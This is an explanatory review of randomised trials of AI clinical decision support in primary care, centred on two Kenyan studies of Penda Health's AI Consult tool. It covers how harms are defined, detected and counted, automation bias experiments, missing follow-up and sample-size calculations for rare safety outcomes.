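# Randomised trials of AI assistance in clinical practice: rare safety outcomes and missing follow-up

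## How AI assistance is tested in clinics, and the statistics involved

In medicine, AI assistance is software that gives a clinician advice or alerts about a patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. Some programs outline suspicious tissue on a colonoscopy video, and others add a risk score to a hospital record. More recent ones use large language models, which read and write ordinary text, to comment on a diagnosis the clinician has just typed. A randomised trial tests such software by assigning clinicians at random to work with or without it. Apart from chance differences, the two groups are then alike in everything else, so a difference in their patients' outcomes points to the software.

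AI assistance affects patients only through the clinician. For an alert to help, it has to be correct, the clinician has to read it, accept it and change the plan, and the change has to matter for an illness that in primary care often clears up anyway. An effect that looks large in the clinical notes can therefore be small for patients. The software can also cause harm if a clinician follows bad advice or stops reading alerts after too many useless ones (alert fatigue).

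### Why trials usually randomise clinicians

Randomising individual patients works badly in these trials because clinicians can apply what they learn from the tool to patients in the control group, a problem called contamination. A clinician whose screen warned on Monday about a missing temperature reading may well take the reading on Tuesday for a control patient, and the trial then compares assisted care with partly assisted care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, gave contamination as their reason for randomising clinicians in Kenya, since nobody can realistically switch between working with and without the tool from one patient to the next. Most investigators in the field have avoided randomising individual patients. *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System*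 (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 randomised trials of decision support built into health records, of which 55 randomised clusters (whole groups of patients at once), 27 randomised clinicians and 24 randomised patients.

Randomising clinicians reduces contamination but does not eliminate it, because colleagues in the same building talk about their cases. Agweyu and colleagues point out that this contamination pushes the result towards no difference. That error is cautious in a trial looking for a benefit, but not in a trial meant to rule out harm, where it makes a harmful tool look safer than it is. Randomising whole clinics would prevent most of the contamination, but a network of 16 clinics would then have only 16 units to randomise, and clinics differ a good deal in the patients they see.

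### AI Consult

AI Consult is the language-model tool in the record system of Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship year and often work without a senior colleague to consult. In the tool's first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get comments. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version, which both Kenyan studies tested, runs automatically.

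The tool runs whenever the clinician fills in one of five fields (chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis, medications) and moves on. The record system sends everything written so far, without the patient's identifiers, to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. It also sends a standing instruction that describes Penda's circumstances, summarises the relevant guidelines and gives worked examples of how to assign the colours. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green shows as a checkmark and means no concern. Yellow shows as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but may then leave the plan unchanged.

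Much of the work went into deciding when to call the model and what should trigger an alert. Penda first tried calling the model only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, but gaps in the patient's history mostly do not, because in early testing those gaps triggered more alerts than clinicians could act on.

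The tool also has a shadow mode, in which it runs and logs its alerts but displays nothing. Penda used this mode for the clinicians without access in the 2025 study, so Korom and colleagues could count how many visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved. This measure doesn't require reaching the patient by phone afterwards, but it relies on the tool's own assessment of the notes and doesn't show whether the patient recovered.

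### The two Kenyan studies

The 2025 Penda study ended on 18 April 2025. The Kenyan trial published in June 2026 enrolled its first patient four days later, in the same network.

| | 2025 Penda study (Korom and colleagues) | 2026 Kenyan trial (Agweyu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 (enrolment) |
| Setting | 15 clinics, Nairobi County | 16 clinics, Nairobi and Kiambu counties |
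| Clinicians with / without AI Consult | 57 / 49 | 52 / 51 |
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Allocation | Random, half the clinicians in each clinic | Random, in blocks of four, six or eight clinicians |
| Main outcomes | Errors rated by physicians; patients' own reports | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Contact with patients afterwards | Penda's routine call at 8 days | Research assistants' calls at days 3 and 14 |
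| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

Penda has somewhat more than 100 clinical officers and each study included just over 100, so some of the trial's control clinicians had presumably used AI Consult in the weeks before it. They would have kept what they had learned from the tool after the investigators switched it off.

The 2025 study was a quality improvement study. Penda had decided to give the tool to half its clinicians, and Penda and OpenAI studied that rollout using data the clinics routinely collect, which is how the study became so large. Clinicians recorded 87,931 visits in the period. Of these, 52,409 met the criteria, and in 40,745 of those the patient had agreed to Penda's general consent form. The headline figure is 39,849 visits, but the two groups, of 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. After clinicians had a month to get used to the tool, managers actively promoted it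 with coaching, peer champions and a private ranking that showed each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved.

To measure quality of care, Korom and colleagues drew 5,666 visits at random and gave the notes to 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya. The physicians did not know which group a visit came from. They scored history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, where a 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. Patients reported whether they had improved during the routine calls. Korom and colleagues also checked Penda's patient safety reports for harm.

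The 2026 Kenyan trial recruited patients one by one. Research assistants asked for written consent before the consultation and excluded anyone who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral, and anyone unable or unwilling to take follow-up calls. Excluding emergencies removes the people most likely to die or enter hospital soon afterwards. Excluding people who cannot take calls improves follow-up but leaves the trial with no data on them.

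Treatment failure, the trial's primary outcome, covers a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event, which could be anything from an inappropriate prescription or a missed diagnosis to death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan-registered family physicians judged each reported event without knowing the clinician's group, and a third settled disagreements. Patients and the assistants who telephoned them did not know the group either, but the clinicians necessarily did. Nobody coached or rewarded the clinicians for using AI Consult, so they had less encouragement to use it than clinicians in the 2025 study.

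Penda had split the clinicians within every clinic between the two groups, whereas Agweyu and colleagues describe block allocation but no balancing by clinic, and their two groups of patients ended up unevenly spread across clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 24 patients were in the control group and 329 were patients of clinicians with the tool. If Kawangware's patients are sicker or healthier than others, an unadjusted comparison would include that difference in the tool's apparent effect, so the main analysis adjusts for clinic as well as clinician.

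OpenAI, whose model AI Consult uses, was much more involved in the 2025 study than in the 2026 trial. It funded the 2025 study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting, and seven of the eighteen authors worked there. Hiding the groups from the raters protects the individual scores, but it does not prevent bias in choosing which analyses to run and emphasise. The Gates Foundation paid for the 2026 trial, and PATH, a global health organisation based in Seattle, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult, but it had no role in the trial's design, data, analysis or publication. The trial is not wholly independent of the tool's makers, because its authors include Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, who led the 2025 study and hold stock options in Penda.

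### The statistical terms

Suppose a trial follows 1,000 patients whose clinicians have AI assistance and a control group of 1,000 whose clinicians do not, and treatment fails for 15 patients in the AI group and 20 in the control group. The *event rate* is the share of patients who have the event, here 1.5% and 2%. The *absolute difference* is one rate minus the other, here half a percentage point, or 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The *relative difference* is the absolute difference divided by the control group's rate, here a 25% reduction. A fall from 20 deaths per million to 15 is also a 25% reduction, so the relative difference alone doesn't show how common the event was. Many trials, including the Kenyan one, express the relative difference as an odds ratio, which is the odds of the event in the AI group divided by the odds in the control group. A group's odds are the number of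 patients with the event divided by the number without it. For rare events, the odds ratio is very close to the ratio of the event rates (0.746 against 0.75 in this example).

A *confidence interval* shows how precisely the data estimate a difference. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) explains that if investigators ran the same study many times and calculated the usual 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. In the invented trial, the interval for the absolute difference runs from about 16 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to about 6 more. The data are therefore compatible with a substantial benefit, no effect or a modest harm. Describing the result only as "no significant difference" is accurate but leaves out this range.

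*Power* is the probability that a trial finds a statistically significant difference if a difference of a stated size exists. If AI assistance truly cut treatment failures from 2% to 1.5%, a trial with 1,000 patients in each group would have a power of about 14%, so roughly six such trials in seven would miss the effect. Power depends on the outcome and the size of the effect. The 2026 Kenyan trial aimed for 80% power to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which does not mean it had 80% power to detect a difference in deaths.

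Both calculations assume that patients are independent, which they are not when clinicians are the unit of randomisation. *Clustering* means that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, because they share that clinician's habits and often a neighbourhood. Ninety patients of one clinician who rarely refers anyone to hospital therefore provide less information about referral than ninety patients who each have a different clinician. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the required sample size. With a design effect of 1.5, a trial that would otherwise need 6,000 patients needs 9,000.

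*Intention to treat* means analysing everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned, whatever happened next. A clinician who has AI Consult and ignores every yellow bell still counts as having it. Clinicians who heed alerts may be more careful to begin with, so a comparison restricted to them would mistake the effect of their care for an effect of the tool. The rule is harder to apply when a visit passes from one clinician to another. Korom and colleagues excluded 1,166 visits in which clinicians from both groups took part, mostly because of handovers at shift change, and Agweyu and colleagues excluded 306 such consultations, although both teams describe their analysis as intention to treat. A stricter analysis would have assigned each of these visits to the first clinician's group. The numbers are small, but patients still in the clinic when the shift changes may well be sicker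 than average, and serious harms are concentrated among sick patients.

Missing outcomes come in three kinds, and the difference lies in what the missingness depends on:

- Outcomes are *missing completely at random* if missingness depends on nothing relevant. The physicians in the 2025 Penda study rated only a random draw of visits, so the visits without a rating differ from the others by luck alone. Missing data of this kind cost precision and introduce no bias.
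- They are *missing at random*, a confusing name, if missingness depends only on recorded data. Suppose insured patients answer the telephone more often than patients who pay cash, while among patients who pay the same way, answering has nothing to do with recovery. An analyst who knows how each patient paid can correct for this.
- They are *missing not at random* if missingness also depends on the unseen outcome itself, as when a patient does not answer because she is in hospital.

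Investigators cannot use the collected data to test which of the last two applies, because the test would need the missing outcomes. They can only argue for one or the other from what they know about the patients and how the clinic tried to reach them.

*Confirmatory* analysis tests a hypothesis with an outcome and a method that the investigators fixed before seeing the data. *Exploratory* analysis looks for patterns and yields hypotheses for others to test. The distinction matters because an investigator who makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, where no real difference exists, has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" finding. The Kenyan trial contains both kinds of analysis. The month before enrolment began, the sponsor, PATH, stated in *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) that the aim was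 to reduce return visits for unresolved problems and the need for emergency care. Agweyu and colleagues later added the comparison of hospitalisation or death between the groups, and labelled this and their other later additions nonconfirmatory.

### What reviews of AI trials have found

Few randomised trials of AI in medicine resemble these two. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) covers 86 trials published between 2018 and late 2023. In 46 of them the primary outcome was diagnostic yield or performance, typically how many lesions a doctor found during endoscopy. Another 15 measured patients' behaviour or symptoms, and 18 measured care management, such as how long a patient's blood glucose stayed in the target range. The median trial analysed 359 patients, and 54 of the 86 took place at a single centre.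 A harm that affects one patient in 300 would occur about once in a trial of that size. Investigators reported a favourable primary result in 81% of the trials. Han and colleagues think publication bias has probably inflated that share, and the results mostly concern detection.

Later reviews include some much larger trials, which measure similar outcomes. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, a 2026 review, covers 31 randomised trials with 1,685,717 patients, all but about 71,000 of them in just 11 trials. Significant benefits were found in 22 trials, mostly on intermediate measures of the care process, and about two-thirds of the 31 trials followed patients for less than a year. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, covers 54 randomised trials, only four of them cluster trials, ranging in size from 20 participants to 288,832 clinical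 interactions. Primary care remains little studied. Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, found 19 trials published up to November 2024.

Trials of decision support in health records, the technology most similar to AI Consult, are no better at measuring patient outcomes. Of the 106 trials that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 60 had only process measures as their primary outcome, such as whether the clinician prescribed the recommended drug. Evidence on patient outcomes is even scarcer for regulated devices. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) searched for registered trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025. It linked 34 devices to a trial. Only three of those trials had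 a primary outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life, and nine enrolled more than 500 people. The count includes non-randomised studies and consists largely of imaging products, so it describes the market around AI assistance more than tools like AI Consult.

The evidence is thinnest on harms, partly because so few investigators looked for them. Only 4 of the 106 trials in the review by Chen and colleagues described the results of any errors the software made, and 3 reported monitoring its performance during the trial. Zhong and colleagues found the same gap in primary care, where reports and protocols tended to omit how investigators would identify and analyse the AI's errors. Software errors do not necessarily injure patients, and a reliable count of injuries is hard to find. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, by Kale, Hogg and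 colleagues, sets out a plan to produce one. In their preliminary searches, harm reporting varied widely and trial reports often did not mention adverse events.

Trials that test whether AI assistance harms patients face two problems. The first is that deaths and hospital admissions are so rare in primary care that even the 2026 Kenyan trial, many times larger than the median AI trial, was too small to detect a change in them. The second is that many patients' outcomes are unknown. The 2025 Penda study included four times as many visits as the Kenyan trial but had no report from about 60% of its patients.

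## Deciding what counts as harm and how to detect it

A trial can count only the harms that its investigators have defined and looked for. Defining harm takes some care in trials of AI assistance, because patients can come to harm when advice is missing or ignored as well as when it is wrong.

### How advice can harm a patient

The most obvious harm occurs when a clinician follows wrong advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed records from the first version of AI Consult. They describe a clinician who prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic on the tool's recommendation.

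Clinicians can also ignore correct advice, especially if it arrives among many incorrect alerts. One Penda clinician complained of getting red alerts for injectable drugs even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Korom and colleagues found that at the start of the 2025 study, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Among clinicians with the tool, the share fell to 20% after Penda made the alerts more reliable and began coaching.

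The tool sometimes gives no warning when one is needed. Penda staff reported that a woman in her first trimester received a drug that is unsafe at that stage, and AI Consult had not suggested a safer one. A missing warning does more damage if the clinician takes it as approval, and the green checkmark that AI Consult shows can look like approval.

Korom and colleagues measured how often the checkmark would be wrong. Physicians reading the notes found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the tool's last colour for treatment was green and 68.1% where it was red. For diagnosis, the figures were 20.5% and 46.2%. For investigations, the error rate was about the same after green (30.7%) as after red (29.4%), so the colour didn't help identify errors. These figures include control visits, in which nobody saw a colour, so they don't show whether the checkmark made clinicians less careful.

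A trial can measure harm from an ignored alert or a missing warning if the clinician would have been more careful without the tool. For example, a clinician who expects a warning about drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy may stop checking for them. The ignored alert or missing warning does not by itself leave a patient worse off than one in the control group, whose clinician got no alerts.

The tool may also affect patients it never comments on. In the 2025 study, clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it, and in a busy clinic other patients wait during those extra minutes. In the 2026 trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

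### Measures of harm, from the advice to the patient

Investigators can measure harm at several points between the advice and the patient's death. The Kenyan studies cover the whole range.

| Measure | Frequency | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or inappropriate advice | 42 per 1,000 red alerts reviewed | 2026 trial |
| Treatment error by the clinician | About 570 per 1,000 visits without the tool | 2025 study |
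| Treatment failure within 14 days | 21 per 1,000 patients | 2026 trial |
| Hospitalisation | About 3 per 1,000 patients | 2026 trial |
| Death | About 0.6 per 1,000 patients | 2026 trial |

In the 2025 study, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 12.7% in relative terms and prevented one for every 13.9 visits. Together, these results imply that clinicians without it made a treatment error in about 57% of visits.

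Unsafe advice is easy to record because the software logs all its output and investigators don't have to trace patients. But advice that the clinician rejects doesn't harm the patient. The control group also receives no advice, so investigators can't compare the two groups on this measure unless the tool runs in shadow mode for the controls. A count of unsafe advice therefore measures a hazard, and investigators still have to find out how often that hazard reaches patients.

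Clinicians in both groups can make errors, and errors are common enough for a few thousand rated visits to reveal a difference. However, the raters see only the notes, so if the tool prompts a clinician to write down an examination they would have done anyway, the score improves even though the care is the same. By the end of the 2025 study, the typical note was 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without. Two physicians rating the same visit also agreed only weakly on whether it contained an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a short commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that unusually high baseline error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reported reductions.

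Patients' later behaviour is also an unreliable sign of clinician error. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those whose medicines were all appropriate. They suspect that patients were judging their care by whether they had got the medicine they wanted. A trial that measured harm by outside visits might therefore count better prescribing as a harm.

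Treatment failure, the main outcome of the 2026 trial, is a *composite outcome*, meaning that a patient counts if they have any event on a list. Investigators use composites because uncommon events, counted together, are common enough for a smaller trial to study. But a composite gives every event equal weight, from a return visit with unresolved symptoms to death. Suppose that treatment fails for 98 patients in the control group, three of whom die, and for 92 in the AI group, six of whom die. The composite improves even though deaths double. Trial reports should therefore give each component separately for each group, even when the numbers are too small to test.

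Some components can also rise when care improves. For example, an alert may prompt a clinician to tell a mother to bring her child back if the fever persists. If she does, the return visit may count as a failure although it was good care. Other components are hard to observe. The trial's list includes inappropriate prescriptions and missed diagnoses, but the panel judged only events that had been found during follow-up. Physicians in the 2025 study found treatment errors in more than half of the control visits, while only about 2% of patients in the 2026 trial had a treatment failure of any kind. The composite must have missed most prescribing errors, presumably because they caused no trouble that a patient would mention on the telephone. Agweyu and colleagues consider the best primary outcome for such a general-purpose tool an open question.

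Hospitalisation matters more to patients than most return visits, but it is ambiguous too. If a tool helps a clinician recognise severe pneumonia, the clinician will send the child to hospital, and the admission counts against the tool although it may save the child's life. Admissions also depend on whether the family can pay and whether the hospital has a bed. Deaths are not ambiguous in this way, but there were only six in the whole trial. The trial's definition of a serious adverse event combines deaths and admissions, so it mostly measures admissions, which made up 27 of the 33 events.

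### Staff reports and telephone calls

The 2025 study relied on Penda's patient safety reports to detect serious harm. Since 2020, any staff member has been able to file a report about a harm, a possible harm or a near miss, and Penda's quality team reviews them all. Many reports come from customer service staff who hear that something has gone wrong.

Staff filed 12 reports during the study, five about patients of clinicians without AI Consult and seven about patients of clinicians with it. One patient in each group died. The patient in the control group was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. AI Consult, running in shadow mode, had logged several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The patient in the AI group was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The tool had also produced several red alerts in this case, recommending oxygen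 and another check of the child's breathing. But this was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always show on the screen, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them.

Such accounts are valuable because they show how care failed. For example, an alert may never have appeared on the screen, which is a fault that Penda could fix but that an error rate would not have revealed.

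Voluntary reports, however, do not give a reliable rate. An event is counted only if a member of staff hears of it, connects it with the visit and files a report. Penda may never hear of a patient who dies at home or in another hospital, and nobody knows what share of events staff report. The 2026 trial gives a rough idea of how many deaths are missed. It recorded six deaths among 9,691 patients. At that rate, about 25 deaths would have followed the 39,579 visits in the 2025 study, but staff reported two. An estimate based on six deaths is imprecise, but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval would imply about nine deaths. The comparison is loose because the trial counted deaths from any cause, while staff report only those they connect with care. But the trial also excluded emergencies, which should have made deaths rarer.

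The share of events that staff report may also differ between the groups. Staff who know a colleague is trying new software may watch that colleague's patients more closely, or may hesitate to blame a tool they like. Even if reporting were equal, chance could easily produce a split of seven reports to five.

Reports to regulators have similar faults. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports about medical devices that use machine learning, and 16% of the reports described actual harm. These reports show that harm occurs, but nobody knows how many patients the devices had served, whereas Penda knew its number of visits. The reports also rarely separate the AI's part from that of the hardware or the user.

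In the 2026 trial, research assistants from outside Penda checked for harm by calling patients on days 3 and 14. If a patient did not answer, they called again every day. They did not know which group a patient was in, so any events they missed should have been split about equally between the two groups. A study physician reviewed each suspected adverse event, and the expert panel made the final decision. An independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients.

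Telephone calls still miss harms that patients do not know about, such as a tumour the clinician overlooked, and two weeks is too short for many of these to appear. Calls are also expensive, so much larger trials tend to use registries of deaths and admissions instead.

### Expert reviews of the advice

In the 2026 trial, the expert panel also rated 1,000 of the tool's outputs that had come with a red alert. It considered 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% mostly so, 4.0% neutral, 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 1.1% unsafe and inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's choice unjustified in 71.6%. Since it had rated more than nine in ten outputs at least mostly safe and appropriate, the panel was presumably faulting clinicians mostly for not using good advice.

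The earlier review by Agweyu and colleagues covers the tool's first version, from July to September 2024. Trained physicians examined 1,469 records from a random sample of visits in which a clinician had asked for the tool's fullest form of advice. They found an actively harmful recommendation in 115 records (7.8%), of which 37 raised a major safety concern and 78 a minor one. Most often, the tool recommended an unsuitable medicine (54 cases) or left out a critical possible diagnosis (37 cases). Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result, but the reviewers worked from records and did not contact patients.

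In 67 of the 115 cases (58%), the harmful recommendation appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes, compared with 22% for beneficial advice. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks because harmful advice could be counted even when the clinician changed nothing. If the tool endorsed a wrong prescription already in the notes and the clinician left it in place, the harmful recommendation appeared in the final notes. Beneficial advice counted only if it reduced a risk in the original notes, which normally meant that the clinician had to revise them. When Agweyu and colleagues audited the cases with major concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already recorded, and that many were matters of judgement. One reviewer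 accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns.

It is tempting to read the drop from 7.8% of records in 2024 to 4.2% of red alerts in 2025 as evidence that AI Consult became safer. It may have done, but too much else changed for the figures to show it:

- The 2024 version wrote several paragraphs and, unlike the 2025 version, had no Kenyan guidelines in its instructions. Longer advice gives more opportunities for error.
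- The 2024 sample came from visits in which the clinician had chosen to consult the tool, perhaps because the case was difficult. The 2025 sample contained only red alerts.
- Different physicians used different scales. The 2024 reviewers looked for active harm, while the 2025 scale put "unsafe" and "inappropriate" in the same category.

A fair comparison would run both versions on the same records and have the same reviewers rate the advice without knowing which version produced it.

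Another drawback of sampling only red alerts is that reviewers can find incorrect warnings but hardly any missed ones, because the tool usually returns a green or yellow result when it overlooks a problem. To measure missed warnings and false reassurance, investigators have to include green results in the sample and give reviewers the full notes.

### Experiments on missing and wrong advice

Missing advice may well be a more serious problem than wrong advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford. Expert physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by the harm that would result from wrongly taking or omitting each one. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of the severely harmful errors.

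Wu and colleagues provide a baseline for that share. For a program that picked actions at random, omissions made up 63.9% of severe errors, so much of the imbalance comes from the cases themselves, which offered more important actions to leave out than dangerous ones to take. The models still omitted more than chance would predict. Another program, which recommended only reassurance in every case, made 29 severe errors, compared with 12 to 15 for the best models and about 40 for the worst.

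In this evaluation the models worked alone. When AI Consult fails to mention a test, the clinician may already have ordered it, so omissions could account for a quite different share of harms to patients. Still, the result shows that a safety review that looks only for dangerous recommendations will miss most of a model's severe errors.

Investigators can also plant errors in AI advice to test whether clinicians catch them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's output with too little scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the investigators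 had put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval about 8 to 20). If the scores cover all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three without errors, the flawed recommendations lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

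The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead trained physicians, but it doesn't measure how often patients would be harmed as a result. Half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong, many times the share that reviewers found in AI Consult's output. Rarer errors would mislead physicians less often, though each one might be harder to catch, because people check less when a tool is usually right. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the same design with 72 physicians and a newer ChatGPT model. Some physicians also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light that graded each recommendation using ratings from three language models. They scored higher than those who saw only the recommendations. AI Consult's colours grade the clinician's work and don't indicate how reliable the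 advice is.

Errors that a model makes by itself can mislead physicians too. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI answer with its sources and let them revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and the investigators did not vary the sources at random. Still, the study shows how a rise in average accuracy can conceal errors that the tool introduced.

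### Asking whether the AI caused each event

Investigators often ask experts to judge whether the intervention caused each adverse event. In the 2026 trial, reviewers examined all 33 serious adverse events and judged none of them related to AI Consult. Korom and colleagues similarly found no case among the 12 safety reports in the 2025 study in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

The number of harms attributed to the tool depends on how "actively" is interpreted. In three of the seven reports from the AI group, the tool had failed to suggest a safer course: the drug given in early pregnancy, a child wrongly diagnosed with a peptic ulcer, and a positive test for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* that the clinician missed. Korom and colleagues did not count these as harm from the tool because it had not changed the course of the visit. That is reasonable if the clinician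 would have made the same mistake without the tool. But if the clinician had relied on the tool to catch such mistakes, it contributed to the harm. The record of a single visit can't show which happened.

The review also applied different standards to benefit and harm. In six of the 12 reports, Korom and colleagues credited AI Consult with alerts that might have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen or followed them, but they did not penalise the tool for warnings it failed to give.

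Case review is even less suited to detecting a small increase in a common event. Imagine a trial with 50,000 patients in each group, in which AI assistance raises hospital admissions from 3 to 4 per 1,000 by making clinicians slightly less thorough. The control group has 150 admissions and the AI group has 200. Each of the 200 has an ordinary explanation, such as pneumonia that got worse or malaria that did not respond to treatment. A reviewer reading the files one at a time will probably judge all 200 unrelated to the software, and will be wrong about 50 of them. Nobody can tell from the files which 50 these are, so the harm can be detected only by comparing the number of admissions in the two groups.

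Reviewers who decide whether the software caused an event can't be blinded to the patient's group, because they have to know whether the clinician had the software and what it advised. Their opinion of AI can therefore affect the verdict. Counting all admissions and deaths in both groups requires no judgement about cause.

Public statements about the 2026 trial nevertheless rely on these verdicts. Its abstract describes the assistance as safe, citing no related serious events and no safety signal in the independent review. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, says the trial shows that AI "can be integrated safely into real clinical workflows". The verdicts support the narrower claim that reviewers found no serious event they could trace to the tool. The trial's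 later comparison of serious adverse events between the groups is based on very few events.

Case review works well when the records show how the tool contributed to the harm. If the tool recommended ten times the correct dose and the clinician prescribed it, one case is enough to act on. Reviewers can also find individual harms that a comparison of rates would miss. If a tool prevents 50 admissions and causes 50 others, for example, the comparison shows no difference between the groups. When individual records don't reveal the tool's role, investigators have to count every serious event in both groups, whatever its apparent cause, and the trial has to be large enough to distinguish the difference from chance.

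## Calculating how many patients a rare harm requires

To set a trial's size, investigators decide how small a difference they want to be able to detect and calculate how many patients that takes. When a trial randomises clinicians, the simplest method is to calculate the number as if individual patients were being randomised, then multiply it by the design effect to allow for clustering. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015) describe this method in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* and warn that the assumptions behind a simple design effect do not always hold. One of these assumptions fails badly when the supply of clinicians is limited.

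### The formula for comparing two rates

For two groups of equal size, the number of patients needed in each group is

n = (zα + zβ)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

- p₁ is the event rate expected in the control group, and p₂ is the rate in the AI group that the trial should be able to tell apart from it.
- zα sets the risk of a false alarm. It is 1.96 for the usual two-sided 5% threshold.
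- zβ sets the power. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.
- The square bracket measures how much outcomes vary by chance from patient to patient.

The first term is 7.85 at 80% power and 10.5 at 90%, so the higher power requires about a third more patients. The difference between the rates matters far more because the formula squares it, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients required.

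### How the Kenyan trial arrived at 9,000 patients

Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, with 80% power, a design effect of 1.5 and 10% of patients lost to follow-up. Their calculation can be reconstructed in four steps:

1. The bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0099 = 0.0295, and the squared difference is 0.0001. Dividing one by the other gives 295.
2. Multiplying by 7.85 gives about 2,320 patients per group, or 4,630 in all.
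3. The design effect of 1.5 raises the total to about 6,950.
4. Dividing by 0.9, so that 6,950 patients remain after 10% are lost, gives about 7,700.

The trial's stated target was 9,000 patients, and Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the gap. Some statisticians add a continuity correction because events come in whole numbers, which would bring the total to about 8,400. The rest may be rounding, since 100 clinicians with 90 patients each would supply 9,000. The larger target raises power to about 86% on the same assumptions.

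### Was halving treatment failure a realistic aim?

The arithmetic is sound, but the assumed effect was very large. PATH (2025) announced the trial on 11 March, while the 2025 Penda study was still running, so the planners could not have used that study's results. Those results suggest a much smaller effect. In the Penda study, Korom and colleagues found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. Even if clinician error caused every treatment failure, preventing 13–16% of errors would prevent only about 13–16% of failures, unless the tool was especially good at catching the errors most likely to cause failure. Some failures also occur despite correct care, which lowers the figure further.

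The patients' own reports in the 2025 study are consistent with this. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the control group. This relative reduction of about 12% was not statistically significant, and it comes from the minority of patients whom Penda reached.

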